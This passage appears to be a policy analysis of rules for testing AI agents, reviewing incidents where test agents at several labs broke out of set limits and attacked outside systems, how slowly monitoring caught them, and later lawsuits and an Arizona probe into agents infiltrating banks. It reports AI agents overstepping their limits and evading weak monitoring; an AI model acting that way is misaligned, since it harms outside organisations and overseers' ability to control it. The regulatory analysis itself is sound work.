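> It is not an offence to test a listed system without a required safeguard if the tester recorded beforehand why the safeguard had to be off, checked which outside systems the agent could reach, and monitored the run closely enough to stop it before serious harm.

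OpenAI would not have qualified, because its monitoring raised the alarm about ten days after the agents began attacking outside systems. Anthropic would not have qualified either, because nobody had properly checked the connection. AISI had a good reason for its settings and knew that the internet was open, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Its general security monitoring caught the agents about three days after they began to misbehave.

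This result is a little harsh on AISI, which followed the same practice as other testers and reacted quickly. But three organisations made similar mistakes within four months, so the usual practice was probably too lax. For a first breach, an order to improve monitoring would be enough. AISI is already introducing live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and will require testers to justify that access each time. It is also adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended, which matters because both AISI and OpenAI saw agents break the limits set for them on tasks that seemed impossible.

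A tester who wants to remove the filters and give the agent internet access at the same time should need the agency's approval first. The delay would do much less harm than another break-in, and the agency could often suggest using a copy of the websites the agent needs instead.

### Lawsuits and investigations since October

In October, eight American states jointly sued OpenAI, mainly over alleged harm to children, according to the tabloid RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). A court filing by Kansas also refers to agents that hacked into other companies.

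California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian summary of a MediaPost report, the state alleges that OpenAI tested powerful models without enough protection or control, and argues that the possible damage to the public may outweigh the benefits. Of the cases so far, this comes closest to a rule about operating, because the alleged wrong is the way OpenAI ran its tests. But California is suing under its law against unfair business practices, so it is seeking money and a court order, not a conviction.

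A few days earlier, the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. They want the companies to suspend AI development because, they say, the companies cannot adequately control their systems. This demand is much broader, and closer to a ban on making dangerous models than to a rule about running them safely.

Two days after California sued, Arizona announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over an "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that the investigation may not lead to charges. Hacking offences usually require that a person intended the intrusion, which is hard to prove if nobody told the agents to break in. Arizona's general endangerment offence, in section 13-1201 of its Revised Statutes, covers recklessness,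 but only if it creates a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. It would therefore not normally cover an agent entering a bank's systems, or even emptying its customers' accounts.
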